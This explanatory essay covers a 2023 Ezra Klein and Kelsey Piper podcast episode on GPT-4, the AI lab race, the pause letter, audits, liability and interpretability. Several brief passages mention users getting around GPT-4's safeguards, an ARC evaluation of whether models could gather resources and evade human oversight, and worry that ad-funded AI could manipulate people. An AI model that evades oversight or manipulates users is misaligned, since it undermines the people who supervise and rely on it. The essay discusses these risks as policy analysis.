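# Ezra Klein and Kelsey Piper on GPT-4, the race between AI labs and AI risk (2023)

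## The episode and the state of AI in March 2023

On 21 March 2023 the New York Times published an episode of *The Ezra Klein Show* in which the columnist Ezra Klein interviewed Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox who covers advanced AI and the companies that build it. The occasion was GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released a week earlier, on 14 March. The episode has two titles. The Times ran it as *A.I. Is About to Get Much Weirder. Here's What to Watch For*, while in the podcast feed it appears under the calmer *Freaked Out? We Really Can Prepare for A.I.*

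The show notes list the topics Klein and Piper discussed, including whether AI systems have coherent "goals", whether it matters if they do, and whether the disasters ahead will be small enough to learn from or "truly catastrophic". People who work on AI risk call the first kind of disaster a warning shot, meaning an accident serious enough to change policy and small enough to recover from. Klein and Piper also discussed building "social technology" fast enough to withstand malicious uses of AI, how competition between the United States and China shapes AI policy, whether to focus on slowing AI down, and which oversight and regulation could help do it. Some days later, an open letter asking for a six-month pause brought the question of slowing AI down to a much wider public. The list includes only one opinion from a speaker, Piper's increased optimism that year that regulators could be "on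 the ball".

The episode mentioned four pieces of writing, according to the notes. Two are about AI risk, judging by their titles: Piper's "The Case for Taking A.I. Seriously as a Threat to Humanity" and "Let's Think About Slowing Down A.I." by the researcher Katja Grace. The others are Ross Douthat's "The Return of the Magicians" and Sangeeta Singh-Kurtz's "The Man of Your Dreams". Piper recommended Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, the magazine *Asterisk* and Tolkien's *The Silmarillion*.

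The account below relies on those notes for the content of the episode and does not draw on the transcript or the Times episode page. The notes give topics but mostly leave out the answers, so arguments attributed to Piper or Klein come from their own posts and interviews, each given with its date. These include Klein's later conversation with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with its own podcast. The notes contain no list of signs to watch for, although the Times title would lead people to expect one, and they give no basis for guessing what would be on it.

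### Language models and alignment

A language model is a program that continues text. Hsiao and Collins (2023), two Google vice-presidents, called it a "prediction engine" in *Try Bard and share your feedback*. Given a prompt, they wrote, it builds a response one word at a time, choosing from the words likely to come next. It doesn't always choose the most likely word, because doing so makes the text uncreative.

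OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two stages, outlined in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). First, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of public and licensed documents. Second, contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked its outputs from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate model to predict which answer the average rater would prefer, and used those predictions as a reward signal to adjust GPT-4. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

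OpenAI calls this second stage alignment. In its full sense, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. The second stage did little for GPT-4's raw ability, raising its average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams from 73.7% to 74.0%. But together with OpenAI's other safety measures, it made GPT-4 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to comply with requests for forbidden content. Even so, OpenAI described its models after this training as "still quite brittle", and users could find prompts that got around the restrictions. Aligning systems more capable than their makers is the harder part of the problem, because raters can only reward good answers they can recognise.

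### GPT-4's exam scores

The show notes open with GPT-4's exam results, described as "stunning". GPT-4 passed the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, in the 90th percentile, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th. On the LSAT, the law school admissions test, GPT-4 reached the 88th percentile and GPT-3.5 the 40th. On an advanced theory test for sommeliers, according to the notes, GPT-4 beat 77% of test-takers and GPT-3.5 about 46%.

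The first two pairs match OpenAI's table, but the sommelier figures are a misreading. OpenAI lists 77% and 46% as the models' scores on the test and doesn't compare them with human candidates' scores. The notes also leave out the exams on which GPT-4 did badly. It scored between the 8th and 22nd percentile in Advanced Placement English Literature, no better than GPT-3.5, and its rating in Codeforces programming contests was below the 5th percentile.

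A common worry about such scores is that the model has seen the questions before. OpenAI checked for this by searching the training data for fragments of each exam. It found no overlap with the bar exam. It found 39% of the LSAT questions, but GPT-4 did better on the rest, so memorised questions do not explain that result.

The bar exam percentile has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the group of test takers used for comparison. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepted OpenAI's reported score of 298 out of 400 and examined which group put it at the 90th percentile. OpenAI had cited no source for the percentile, and the body that writes the exam publishes none. The nearest public data were old conversion charts from Illinois, and the 90th percentile fits the chart for February 2019. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed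 it in July; in Illinois in February 2021, repeaters outnumbered first-timers by 426 to 284. February candidates also score lower, with a median of about 264, compared with about 282 in July.

Martínez then compared GPT-4's score of 298 with those of different groups. He had no chart for first-time candidates, so he estimated a bell curve, using their average score of 287.6 (143.8 on each half of the exam) and working out the spread from New York's pass rate. GPT-4 scored 10.4 points above that average, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations, which placed it above about 62% of the curve. For people who passed, he excluded scores below 270, the most common pass mark, and ranked GPT-4 among the rest.

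| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | about 68th | 86th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 45th | about 69th | about 15th |

(The abstract of the paper has 48th for the whole exam in the last row. That is the value in Martínez's own conversion table for a score of 300, so 45th looks like the right one for 298.)

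The essay scores may be too high. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% of answers correct against the original 75.7%, but he had less confidence in the essay scores. The researchers who ran the simulated exam had graded GPT-4's essays themselves, without the official rubric or the training that bar examiners get. They compared the essays with sample answers from Maryland whose own scores are unknown. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that those researchers rejected the conclusion of Martínez's paper when he first posted it in May 2023.

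The relevant row of the table depends on the question. GPT-4's score of 298 was enough to pass with a pass mark of 270, whatever its percentile. The bottom row shows fairly clearly that it did not write essays like a practising lawyer. The notes use the score to show how fast the models were improving, and the correction changes little for that purpose. GPT-3.5 also falls when the comparison group changes, to about the 2nd percentile among first-timers, so the jump is 60 percentile points instead of 80. Martínez himself calls the leap impressive.

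### The commercial race

By the time Klein and Piper spoke, the largest technology companies had spent six weeks competing over chatbots. On 6 February Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced a chatbot called Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023), though only "trusted testers" could use it. On 7 February Microsoft (2023) launched a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built in. The chatbot ran on an unnamed OpenAI model that Microsoft described as more powerful than ChatGPT, and Microsoft planned to extend the preview to millions of people within weeks. Google held a search event on 8 February. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, did not think it was a coincidence that Google's post and event fell on either side of Microsoft's launch.

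Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the launch audience that "a race starts today" and that Microsoft would move fast, in remarks that Thompson reproduced in Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. Speaking to The Verge about Google, he said, "I want people to know that we made them dance," a line that Fortune (2023) picked up. He said that search was, as far as he knew, the most profitable business on the planet, and that Google had most of it. Microsoft needed only a few more users to come out ahead, while Google had to keep all of its users and all of its margin. A challenger in that position has good reason to release a product early and put up with some embarrassment.

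Within days, Microsoft admitted that in chats of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or that users could provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone", as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, the day the Klein episode came out. In the announcement, Hsiao and Collins warned that such models can state false things with confidence, and showed Bard getting the scientific name of a houseplant wrong.

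The unnamed model in Bing was GPT-4. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on it for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft (2023) wrote in April that it had worked with the model for months before the release. So members of the public were talking to an early GPT-4 in February, weeks before OpenAI published its account of the model's risks.

Spending more money could also produce better models fairly reliably, which raised the stakes. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the results of small models, where C is the computing power used in training, L is the model's error in predicting text, and c is the error that remains however much computing power is used. The company accurately predicted GPT-4's final error soon after training began, using models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Some specific skills remained hard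 to predict. A company could therefore be fairly sure that a larger model would predict text better without knowing everything it would be able to do.

Jack Clark, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the rival company Anthropic, argued in his newsletter, *Import AI 321*, that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full range of what GPT-4 could do when they released it. He said the public would discover its capabilities, including misuses, over the following years. He found the model more interesting as a political object than a technical one, and compared it to a large refinery at the start of the oil era, controlled by a single private company. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and computing power, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety.

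OpenAI was also worried about the race. The GPT-4 report includes a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and what it has done about them. In the card's section on acceleration, OpenAI raised concerns about race dynamics, the pressure on a company or country to move faster and take less care because a rival may get ahead. It feared this pressure would lower safety standards, spread bad habits through the industry and bring powerful AI sooner. It gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch. If those six months ran up to 14 March, the last five weeks overlapped with Bing's public preview.

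OpenAI also tried to predict how releasing GPT-4 would affect the race. It asked forecasters with strong records in prediction contests how changes to the release's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect signs of acceleration. They expected that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would announcing it more quietly than GPT-3. The card gives no numbers for either prediction, and OpenAI described the method as experimental. The company did not wait the extra six months, and it doubted that a quiet launch would help much when a model offered new abilities that anyone could try. It expected GPT-4 to affect other countries mainly by raising demand for competing products there.

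A footnote in the same section quotes OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The pledge applies only when a project is that close, and it did not limit competing product launches like those Microsoft and Google had made in February.

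## Piper's case for slowing down and for outside audits

Piper wanted the labs to slow down long before OpenAI's pledge to stop competing would apply. She made her case in *Is it time for a pause?*, published on 30 March 2023, nine days after the episode. The post appeared on Planned Obsolescence, a new blog about the future of AI that she ran with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk. They aimed the blog at a broader audience than the specialist forums where they and their colleagues usually argued.

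Piper had been reporting on AI risk for more than four years by then. The episode's notes include her 2018 Vox article, which covered the basics of AI and the arguments that it could be dangerous, according to CHAI (2018), a research centre at Berkeley. She had quoted CHAI's Stuart Russell. In *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating* (2022), she wrote that AI safety had long suffered from being about a far-off problem, but that the problem had now arrived and it wasn't clear that anyone would solve it in time. She is close to the people she reports on. Scott Alexander, recommending the new blog in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, called her and Cotra "AI safety veterans" with many contacts in industry and research. Her *Field Guide to AI Safety*, written for the magazine Asterisk, was about how much those people disagree.

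### The argument for more time

Piper's case started from a forecast by many of the people building powerful AI, who expected that within three to five years they would develop a system that would permanently change the world. She thought they were reasonably likely to be wrong, but she wasn't sure, and she suspected they would be entirely right if they had fifteen or twenty years. Her case therefore needs only a fair chance that their dates are correct. She has not become more sceptical since then. In *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (2025), she wrote that AI was not slowing down.

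Piper thought the problems of making AI go well were "enormous, terrifying" but solvable. She worried more about the lack of time than about the difficulty, and was much more optimistic about humanity working things out in twenty years than in five.

Slowing down helps only if researchers can use the extra time, and Piper thought that in 2023 they finally could. For decades people had speculated about alignment without any system worth experimenting on. GPT-4 and models like it were powerful enough for researchers to study how they work, try to change their behaviour, measure their abilities and look for signs of deception. She called this a "golden age for alignment work" and expected that five years of it could bring a lot of progress. A critic could object that lessons from GPT-4 may not carry over to a system more capable than the people checking its answers. In Piper's ideal world, the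 labs would stop after GPT-4, reflect and run safety tests, make their models slightly bigger, and stop again, over and over, so that each new model would be only a little more capable than the last one studied.

Piper proposed slowing the training of much larger language models rather than all AI research. Much of that research goes on in universities, nonprofits and all over the internet, and she thought it would be hard to slow by decree.

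She did not expect the ideal schedule to happen either. Failing that, she thought it was most important to stop when the next model would be "powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely", and then take as long as alignment required, using existing models to help. She thought an earlier pause would be useful mostly as preparation, because people would have to learn to recognise that point and stop there.

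*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, a later forum post, argues against this order of priorities. The economic incentive to continue is greatest when AI is about to match people. An AI that can speed up safety work can also speed up capabilities work, and probably by more, because capability gains are easy to measure and AI tends to do best at measurable tasks. And if one person in a garage can do research that used to take a team of PhDs, secret work becomes much harder to catch. This is a serious problem for Piper, whose plan puts the longest pause at the point where stopping is hardest. She also wanted to slow down immediately, and early agreements might make the later one easier, but she didn't explain how anyone would enforce the later one. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* (2026) argues for slowing AI progress instead of halting it. A reader's comment on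 that post is closer to Piper's ideal schedule, because it would make further progress wait for broad agreement that scientists understand the most powerful existing systems.

### The open letter

Piper was responding to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter was dated 22 March but became public on 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that it had more than 1,100 signatories. By 5 May it had 27,565. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs did not act quickly.

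During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for developers whose models cause harm. OpenAI had written that independent review before training future systems might become important "at some point", and the signatories replied that this point had arrived.

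Piper liked the direction. Her conversations in Silicon Valley and Washington led her to think that slowing down had become a much more mainstream idea in six months, which fits the optimism about regulators that the show notes attribute to her. (By September 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki hoped for voluntary slowdowns until shared safety standards exist, according to a statement quoted in Sloan's 2026 *Pacing consensus*.) But Piper had no strong opinion on whether signing was wise, and had four doubts about whether this particular pause would help.

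Piper thought audits might be a better thing to ask for than a pause. She wanted labs to commit to a third-party audit of each new generation of models for dangerous capabilities, and she was "much more excited" about requiring audits and oversight before training than about pauses, which are hard to enforce. The letter also included audits, so the disagreement was partly about order. The institute wanted a pause in which to develop the audits, while Piper would have asked for them directly. Klein has had doubts about audits.

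A version of such audits already existed. Beth Barnes led a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, that tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude could gain resources on their own and evade human oversight. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with Asterisk, Barnes said someone should check whether potentially very dangerous systems are safe before companies build them, and certainly before giving them internet access.

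Checking before training is hard because there is no model to test yet. An auditor would have to test the previous model and estimate how much more the next one could do. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's overall error this way but not all of its specific skills, so an auditor would need to leave some margin and stop a lab before its models became dangerous. Luca Righetti addressed this problem in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, published on *Planned Obsolescence* in August 2024. He argued for spending less time proving that today's AIs are safe and more time working out how to tell whether tomorrow's are dangerous.

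Piper also wondered whether the request was too small. She wanted something continuous and more ambitious than a single six-month pause, and she thought the letter's signatories would agree. She said she didn't know whether a step in the right direction would help everyone see the problem or mislead people about how much it would take to solve it.

Another worry was that the labs would spend the six months waiting and then go straight back to training, which might lead people to conclude that the pause was for show. She thought the pause would be worthwhile if it produced binding standards, good tests for danger and a much larger public debate. The institute's own *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published the day after her post, did little to remove this doubt. It conceded that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and said the institute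 hoped the pause would channel political will towards them.

### How a pause could tighten the race

Piper's remaining doubt was that the pause would constrain companies unevenly. Almost no lab could train a model larger than GPT-4 within six months anyway, so OpenAI might be the only one that had to decide whether to pause. The signatories Kahn listed included the heads of two other AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, who by Piper's reasoning probably gave up nothing by signing. She expected regulation to win less support if it looked like an attempt to hold back a commercial rival.

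She also worried about what rivals would do during a pause. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a leading lab has just finished a GPT-4-class model, its nearest rival is eight months behind, and each needs twelve months to train the next generation. Without a pause, the leader finishes its next model in month 12 and the rival in month 20. If a pause stops all training above GPT-4's level for the first six months, the leader finishes in month 18. The rival spends the pause building its own GPT-4-class model, which the rules allow, and completes it in month 8, after the pause has ended. It still finishes its next model in month 20, now two months after the leader instead of eight.

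| Rule (invented figures) | Leader's next model | Rival's next model | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | month 12 | month 20 | 8 months |
| Six-month pause above GPT-4's level | month 18 | month 20 | 2 months |
| Two-month audit before each lab's next model | month 14 | month 22 | 8 months |

The pause delays the next model by six months, but it also cuts the time the leader can spend on safety testing without losing first place from eight months to two. Piper feared that OpenAI would respond by attempting an even larger training run than it had planned, to get ahead again. In reply to a related objection about other countries, the Future of Life Institute wrote that six months was not long enough for others to catch up. That is true in this example, but the leader still loses three quarters of its margin. If its lead had been four months, the rival would have reached GPT-4's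 level during the pause, and both would have started the next model on the same day.

The example probably overstates the loss, because the letter allowed other research and the leader could have used the six months to prepare. The institute also believed that the labs would like to stop but felt pressure to continue, and that a public commitment from all of them to pause would relieve that pressure. This argument is much stronger for labs that are level with each other than for a lab that has to stop while the others catch up.

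As the last row of the table shows, an audit applies to every lab when it reaches the limit, whereas a pause delays only the labs that are at the limit on its set dates. This makes audits attractive. Piper wanted a policy that "creates costs for all players", and an audit requirement would do that, although it might burden a small company more.

A similar worry about countries came up in the exchange over *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* (2026). One participant argued that politics would make a pause by a single country very attractive, because verification for an international pause takes a long time to set up and voters who simply dislike AI don't need it.

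### Matthew Barnett's objections

The researcher Matthew Barnett set out his objections to an AI pause in two Twitter threads. A commenter on Piper's post quoted one thread, used GPT to summarise the other, and warned that some of the claims were controversial.

Barnett's main objection was overhang, a stock of unused computing power or know-how that could produce a sudden jump in capability once a pause ends. He argued that AI progress had been gradual, partly because no company could quickly make its training runs a million times larger. That might change if a ban limited the size of training runs while computing power kept growing. He thought sudden progress was less safe because it would be harder to predict and cope with.

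This matters more the longer the pause lasts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that better chips and methods make the largest feasible training run four times as powerful every year. The next run could be twice as powerful as the last one after a six-month pause, and 64 times as powerful after three years. So the objection is fairly weak against the open letter but much stronger against the pause Piper cared about most, which would last as long as alignment took.

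Her step-by-step schedule partly addresses this objection, because there would be no 64-fold jump if regulators raised the limit fourfold at a time, with tests in between. Barnett accepted that this could work in theory but thought it very risky, because a government might drop the limit overnight, for example if a global war broke out and the United States wanted powerful AI to win it. Fear of a sudden end would also lead people to keep extending the ban, which would make the overhang larger. Piper doesn't reply to this in her post. Audits on their own avoid most of the problem because training continues, but a lab that fails an audit has to stop, and its overhang then starts growing too.

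Barnett also argued that one leader with a clear margin is safer than several labs close together, because it has room to slow down when it gets near dangerous AI. A six-month ban would shrink OpenAI's lead and give it more reason to cut corners. Piper had raised nearly the same point herself, and her audits largely address it. Her final pause does not, because a lab that stops alone when it nears dangerous AI stays ahead only as long as its lead lasts. An open-ended pause would need its rivals to stop as well. Barnett's argument also assumes that the leader will use its margin to be cautious, but OpenAI had let Microsoft release an early GPT-4 to the public five weeks before the official launch.

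Better algorithms are a harder problem for Piper because they keep making powerful models cheaper to train. A limit on the size of training runs would hold back the largest companies while more and more small ones became able to compete. Piper had already granted that the scattered research behind these improvements would be hard to slow. The Future of Life Institute suggested defining the limit by the computation used in training, but a fixed limit would miss a growing number of dangerous models every year. Audits that test what a model can do would stay effective for longer, provided the auditors know the model exists.

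Finally, Barnett complained that the letter lacked a clear rule for ending the pause and a detailed plan for afterward. Piper at least proposed stopping when a model is about to make humans obsolete and continuing once alignment is good enough, but she offered no measurable sign of either.

### What delay would cost

A slowdown also delays whatever good AI would do. Piper discussed this in *The costs of caution* (2023), after Josh Cason objected on Twitter that people with terminal illnesses did not have time to wait out a moratorium. She thought his objection deserved a full response. About 150,000 people die every day, she wrote, nearly all of them from causes that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent. Five million families a year lose a child under five, and hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty.

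Piper expected that AI able to do everything scientists do would replace tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers with hundreds of millions of better ones. Someone who thought we might cure cancer by 2200 should then expect a good chance of a cure within years of such AI arriving. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best shot at living more than a few years longer. She still wanted to slow down, because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high. She added in a footnote that this judgement assumed little progress on building such systems safely.

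Readers disputed how large the benefits would be. One pointed out that researchers designed the COVID vaccine quickly and that trials and manufacturing took most of the time. Another replied that even with years of trials, AI arriving in 2035 could bring a cancer cure forward from 2200 to 2040. A third asked why new cures would reach poor people when many existing ones do not. Others suggested slowing only language models and leaving medical AI alone. That would preserve some of the benefits, but not the ones Piper had in mind, which depend on AI that can do any research a person can.

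Piper's figures allow a rough calculation that she did not do herself. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 27 million people die in six months, or about a third of one percent of the eight billion people alive. Suppose AI would prevent all deaths from the day it arrived, and a pause would delay it by the full six months. Counting only people now living, the pause would then be worth it if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about a third of a percentage point. This calculation overstates how many deaths the delay would cause, because no technology would end all deaths at once. It is less clear that six months would lower the risk by even that much. Piper thought that a few months off would gain little unless people used them to set up binding standards and good tests.

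## Klein's case for slowing AI by raising standards

Klein also wanted binding standards, but he would have asked for them directly and let the delay follow from them. He worried first about how fast AI would change society. On 19 March, two days before the Piper episode, he published an audio essay, *My View on A.I.* (2023). According to its notes, he concluded that society was in a "potentially brief interregnum" before AI began changing things much faster than was safe.

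He explained what he would do about it in July 2023, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. Wiblin recalled that Klein had been "kind of positive" about slowing AI down when he talked to Piper, so that society would have more time to notice problems and fix them. What was the best way to do it? Klein said that you slow AI down by "forcing it to be better". He didn't think a politician could win by telling companies to slow down, or to pause because they might kill everybody. But he thought one could win by telling them what they must achieve before they release a product, because Americans already accept rules like that. Nobody may build a nuclear power plant as fast as possible by cutting every corner. (Klein added that in the United States you "kind of can't" build one at all, so his own example shows that standards can also stop an industry.)

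### Two races

Klein saw two races driving the development of AI, one between companies and one between countries. The兴 main companies were Microsoft, Google and Meta, with Anthropic somewhat behind, and the main countries were the United States and China. He said the pressure to stay ahead was more direct than any other, and that the warning "they're going to get ahead of you" overrode every other concern.

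He called this a banal point that many people had made, but it explains why people worried about AI keep building it. A company that spends three more months on testing loses customers now to a known rival. The testing may prevent an accident, but most of the benefit would go to people outside the company, and nobody can be sure the accident would have happened. The rival may also release an equally risky model in the meantime. An executive can reasonably conclude that holding back alone would achieve very little, even if executives at every other company are thinking the same thing.

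Klein told Wiblin that he knew many people who worked at AI labs despite being terrified of AI, and who readily admitted that they couldn't stop the competition. He thought they stayed mostly because the work was fun. The New York Times' notes for his *Hard Fork* podcast episode, *A.I. Vibe Check With Ezra Klein + Kevin Tries Phone Positivity*, similarly describe researchers who find the prospect of discovery "too sweet to ignore". Klein doubted that the people in charge had much more freedom. He didn't think Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would keep his job for long if he announced that AI had gone too far.

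A law that binds every company removes much of this problem, since none falls behind a domestic rival by obeying it. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, made the same argument in June 2023, saying in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework* that companies might not add guardrails if their competitors didn't have to. He also warned that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead of us and set the rules of the game".

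American standards don't end that race, because they don't bind laboratories in China. In GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026), the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan still blamed competition with China for making a slowdown harder. Klein's approach has a modest advantage over a pause, because its supporters can argue that reliable AI is useful in a race, whereas a pause looks like lost time.

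### How business models decide which AI gets built

Klein thought people worried about AI had neglected how companies would make money from it. In his view, investment goes to the systems that quickly win customers and look profitable, so those systems largely determine what kind of AI we get.

His example was AlphaFold, an AI system from Google's DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. Klein thought that scientific systems like this could be better for humanity than chatbots, but that investors were much more interested in something they could plug into a search engine right away. He also thought chatbots were ideally suited to producing "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech without regard for the truth. When Klein asked one for a college application essay about a childhood car accident, it wrote an "amazing" essay about learning to trust his body again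 through martial arts and working with other crash survivors, none of which had happened. He worried that a flood of such text would make it harder to find anything true, even if nobody was spreading disinformation.

How a company makes money also affects what its AI tries to do. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* summarised Klein's earlier argument that business models deserved more attention than speed. AI systems funded by advertising might become very good at manipulating people, which would be dangerous however slowly they arrived. Talking to Wiblin, Klein added the example of a trading fund that gives a system market data and tools and tells it to make as much money as it can, without really understanding what it has built.

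Klein himself raised an objection to his preference for narrow systems like AlphaFold. If general AI is coming soon, it will outdo all of them, and the time spent on them will have been wasted. He answered that he was fairly sceptical in 2023 that such AI would arrive soon, so this part of his case depends on a forecast. His worry about manipulation would hold even if the forecast were wrong, because a more capable system would presumably be better at manipulating people.

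### Requirements before release

Klein's main example of a standard was interpretability, the ability to explain, from a model's inner workings, why it produces a given output. In 2023 AI companies didn't know how to do this for their large models. Klein thought it would be possible to win a political fight to require a level of interpretability that would make the major systems of the day "null and void". Companies would then have to learn how their models worked before they could sell them.

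Raising standards partly addresses Piper's worry that the labs would wait out a six-month pause, because a requirement stays until somebody meets it. A lab therefore gains nothing by waiting and has a strong reason to pay for the research needed to meet the requirement.

Klein pointed to Schumer, who had made "explainability" one of the goals of his plan for AI legislation and called it perhaps the greatest challenge in AI. Klein said Schumer kept it in even though people had told him it might be impossible. But Schumer's goal was weaker than interpretability. He wanted users to get a simple account of why a system gave a particular answer and where the answer came from. He said the average person didn't need to know the inner workings, and that forcing companies to reveal their algorithms would stifle innovation. A chatbot can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it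 produced its answer. If a loosely written law accepted such explanations, companies could comply without slowing down.

Companies may also support standards because they expect to meet them. Google's Kent Walker told Lawfare that he favoured "light-touch regulation" that would create standards and remain "pro-innovation". Such support would help a bill pass, but Google probably wouldn't support a bill that made its main products illegal.

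Another weakness is that Klein's rule applies only at release, so a lab could keep training more powerful models and use them internally. The lack of sales might put off investors, but a lab that expected the models to speed up its own research could decide they were worth the money.

### Liability

Like the signatories of the open letter, Klein wanted to look at developers' legal liability. The United States had placed almost no liability on social media companies for what people posted, and he wasn't sure AI should work the same way. A business that buys access to a model from OpenAI may have little power over how the model behaves. If the law put more responsibility on OpenAI, the company would have to be "pretty damn sure" that the model worked before releasing it.

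Klein wanted limits on developers' liability. A microwave manufacturer, he said, isn't responsible if he hits someone with the microwave, but it is responsible if the microwave explodes because the company made it badly. The manufacturer also has to allow for some misuse, such as a four-year-old pounding on all the buttons at once. For AI, he expected a law to cover harms that a developer could reasonably have predicted, prevented or tested for, and he was content to let courts decide what "reasonably" meant. A company would then want a record of thorough testing to show a judge. It would also have to worry about a judge reading emails that showed managers had released a model to beat Google even though staff said it wasn't ready.

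Wiblin asked about a model that helped someone make a biological weapon. Klein thought the models of 2023 weren't good enough to really help. If they had been, he said, releasing them would have been negligent, because the companies knew that users could get around their safeguards.

An example with invented figures shows how liability could slow a release, and when it might not. Suppose two more months of testing would cost a company $100 million in lost sales and cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 4% to 1%. Without liability, the company loses $100 million by testing. With full liability, testing also saves it an expected $150 million in damages (3% of $5 billion), so it gains by testing. Now suppose the accident would cost $1 trillion and testing would cut its chance from 0.4% to 0.1%. Testing would save society an expected $3 billion. But if the company is worth only $20 billion,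 that is roughly the most it can lose, so testing saves it just $60 million, less than the $100 million in lost sales. Liability therefore works best for accidents whose damages a company could pay and survive, and much less well for the catastrophes that worry Piper.

Some people would rely on liability more than Klein would. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz preferred it to laws about training techniques, because governments are slow to undo a bad requirement and developers would probably replace a banned technique with something worse. Klein's interpretability rule avoids part of this objection because it would specify a result and leave the method open. It would still be hard to repeal if Congress set the required level wrong.

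### Manipulation, public money and prizes

When asked how to change business models, Klein admitted that he didn't really have a plausible policy. He said that if he were king, he would ban companies from making money by using AI to manipulate consumers. He had in mind companions such as Replika and Pi, which hold personal conversations with their users. Pi impressed him, but he found it scary to imagine a system that got to know someone over years and used that knowledge to change what they did. He didn't say how a regulator would distinguish manipulation from ordinary advertising, which would be the hard part of writing such a law.

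Klein was much more confident about public research money. Wiblin described proposals for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", with billions in government spending on the technical problems. Klein supported the spending but not the name, since he thought most people didn't believe they needed one. He thought a country could afford AI research that was expensive for a company. He wanted a good share of the money to go to safety and interpretability, and some to AI for public needs that no business model served. Wiblin worried that researchers would divert the money into making AI more capable. Klein thought Congress could deal with that in the usual way, by writing the purpose into the budget.

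He also suggested that the government offer prizes. It could list drugs it wanted or scientific problems it wanted solved, and pay, say, a billion dollars to whoever built an AI that solved one. As far as Klein knew, nobody had paid DeepMind for AlphaFold. He compared the idea to the clean-energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act, which made a business model the government liked more profitable.

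Prizes pay only for the discovery, and Klein later put more emphasis on the steps after it. In Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025), he said AI might soon produce many more promising drugs, but a lack of test animals and human volunteers would then hold them up. All this spending would change what people build without directly slowing AI down, and it might even speed up AI as a whole.

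### Doubts about audits, licences and an international agency

Piper's preferred measure, third-party audits, appealed to Klein in theory. But he had talked to some auditors and was "very far from convinced" that they understood the models well enough. He feared "audit-washing", in which a company treats a passed audit as proof that its model is safe. An auditor who spends a month trying to get dangerous help from a model, and fails, has shown only that those attempts didn't work. Klein also asked how anyone could audit a system that kept learning after release, since the model in use would no longer be the one that had passed.

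This doubt also complicates Klein's own proposals. Somebody has to check whether a model meets a standard before release, and a court deciding whether a company tested its model reasonably would probably rely on the same small group of experts. Interpretability is a partial exception, because success would give auditors better tools.

Under a licensing system, a company would need government permission to train a very large model, and the government might reserve the most powerful computers for licence holders. Klein thought this made sense to people who saw AI as a dangerous weapon, but would look to those who saw it as a consumer product like a protected monopoly for Google, Meta and Microsoft, which had the lawyers and lobbyists to get through the process. He expected that second view to be a serious obstacle in Congress. The disagreement has lasted, and the notes to The Ezra Klein Show's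 *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) still put the question "What kind of technology is this?" at the centre of American debates about AI.

Klein was also doubtful about an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries use them for peaceful purposes. Uranium is hard to get and enrich, which makes inspection easier, yet he could still point to Israel, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan as signs of the agency's limits. Everyone also knew from Hiroshima onward what nuclear weapons did, whereas AI might not look very destructive until it was too late. He couldn't see how the rules would be enforced, and asked whether the United States would bomb Brazil if Brazil built its own powerful AI. He acknowledged that a very large disaster might make such an agency possible.

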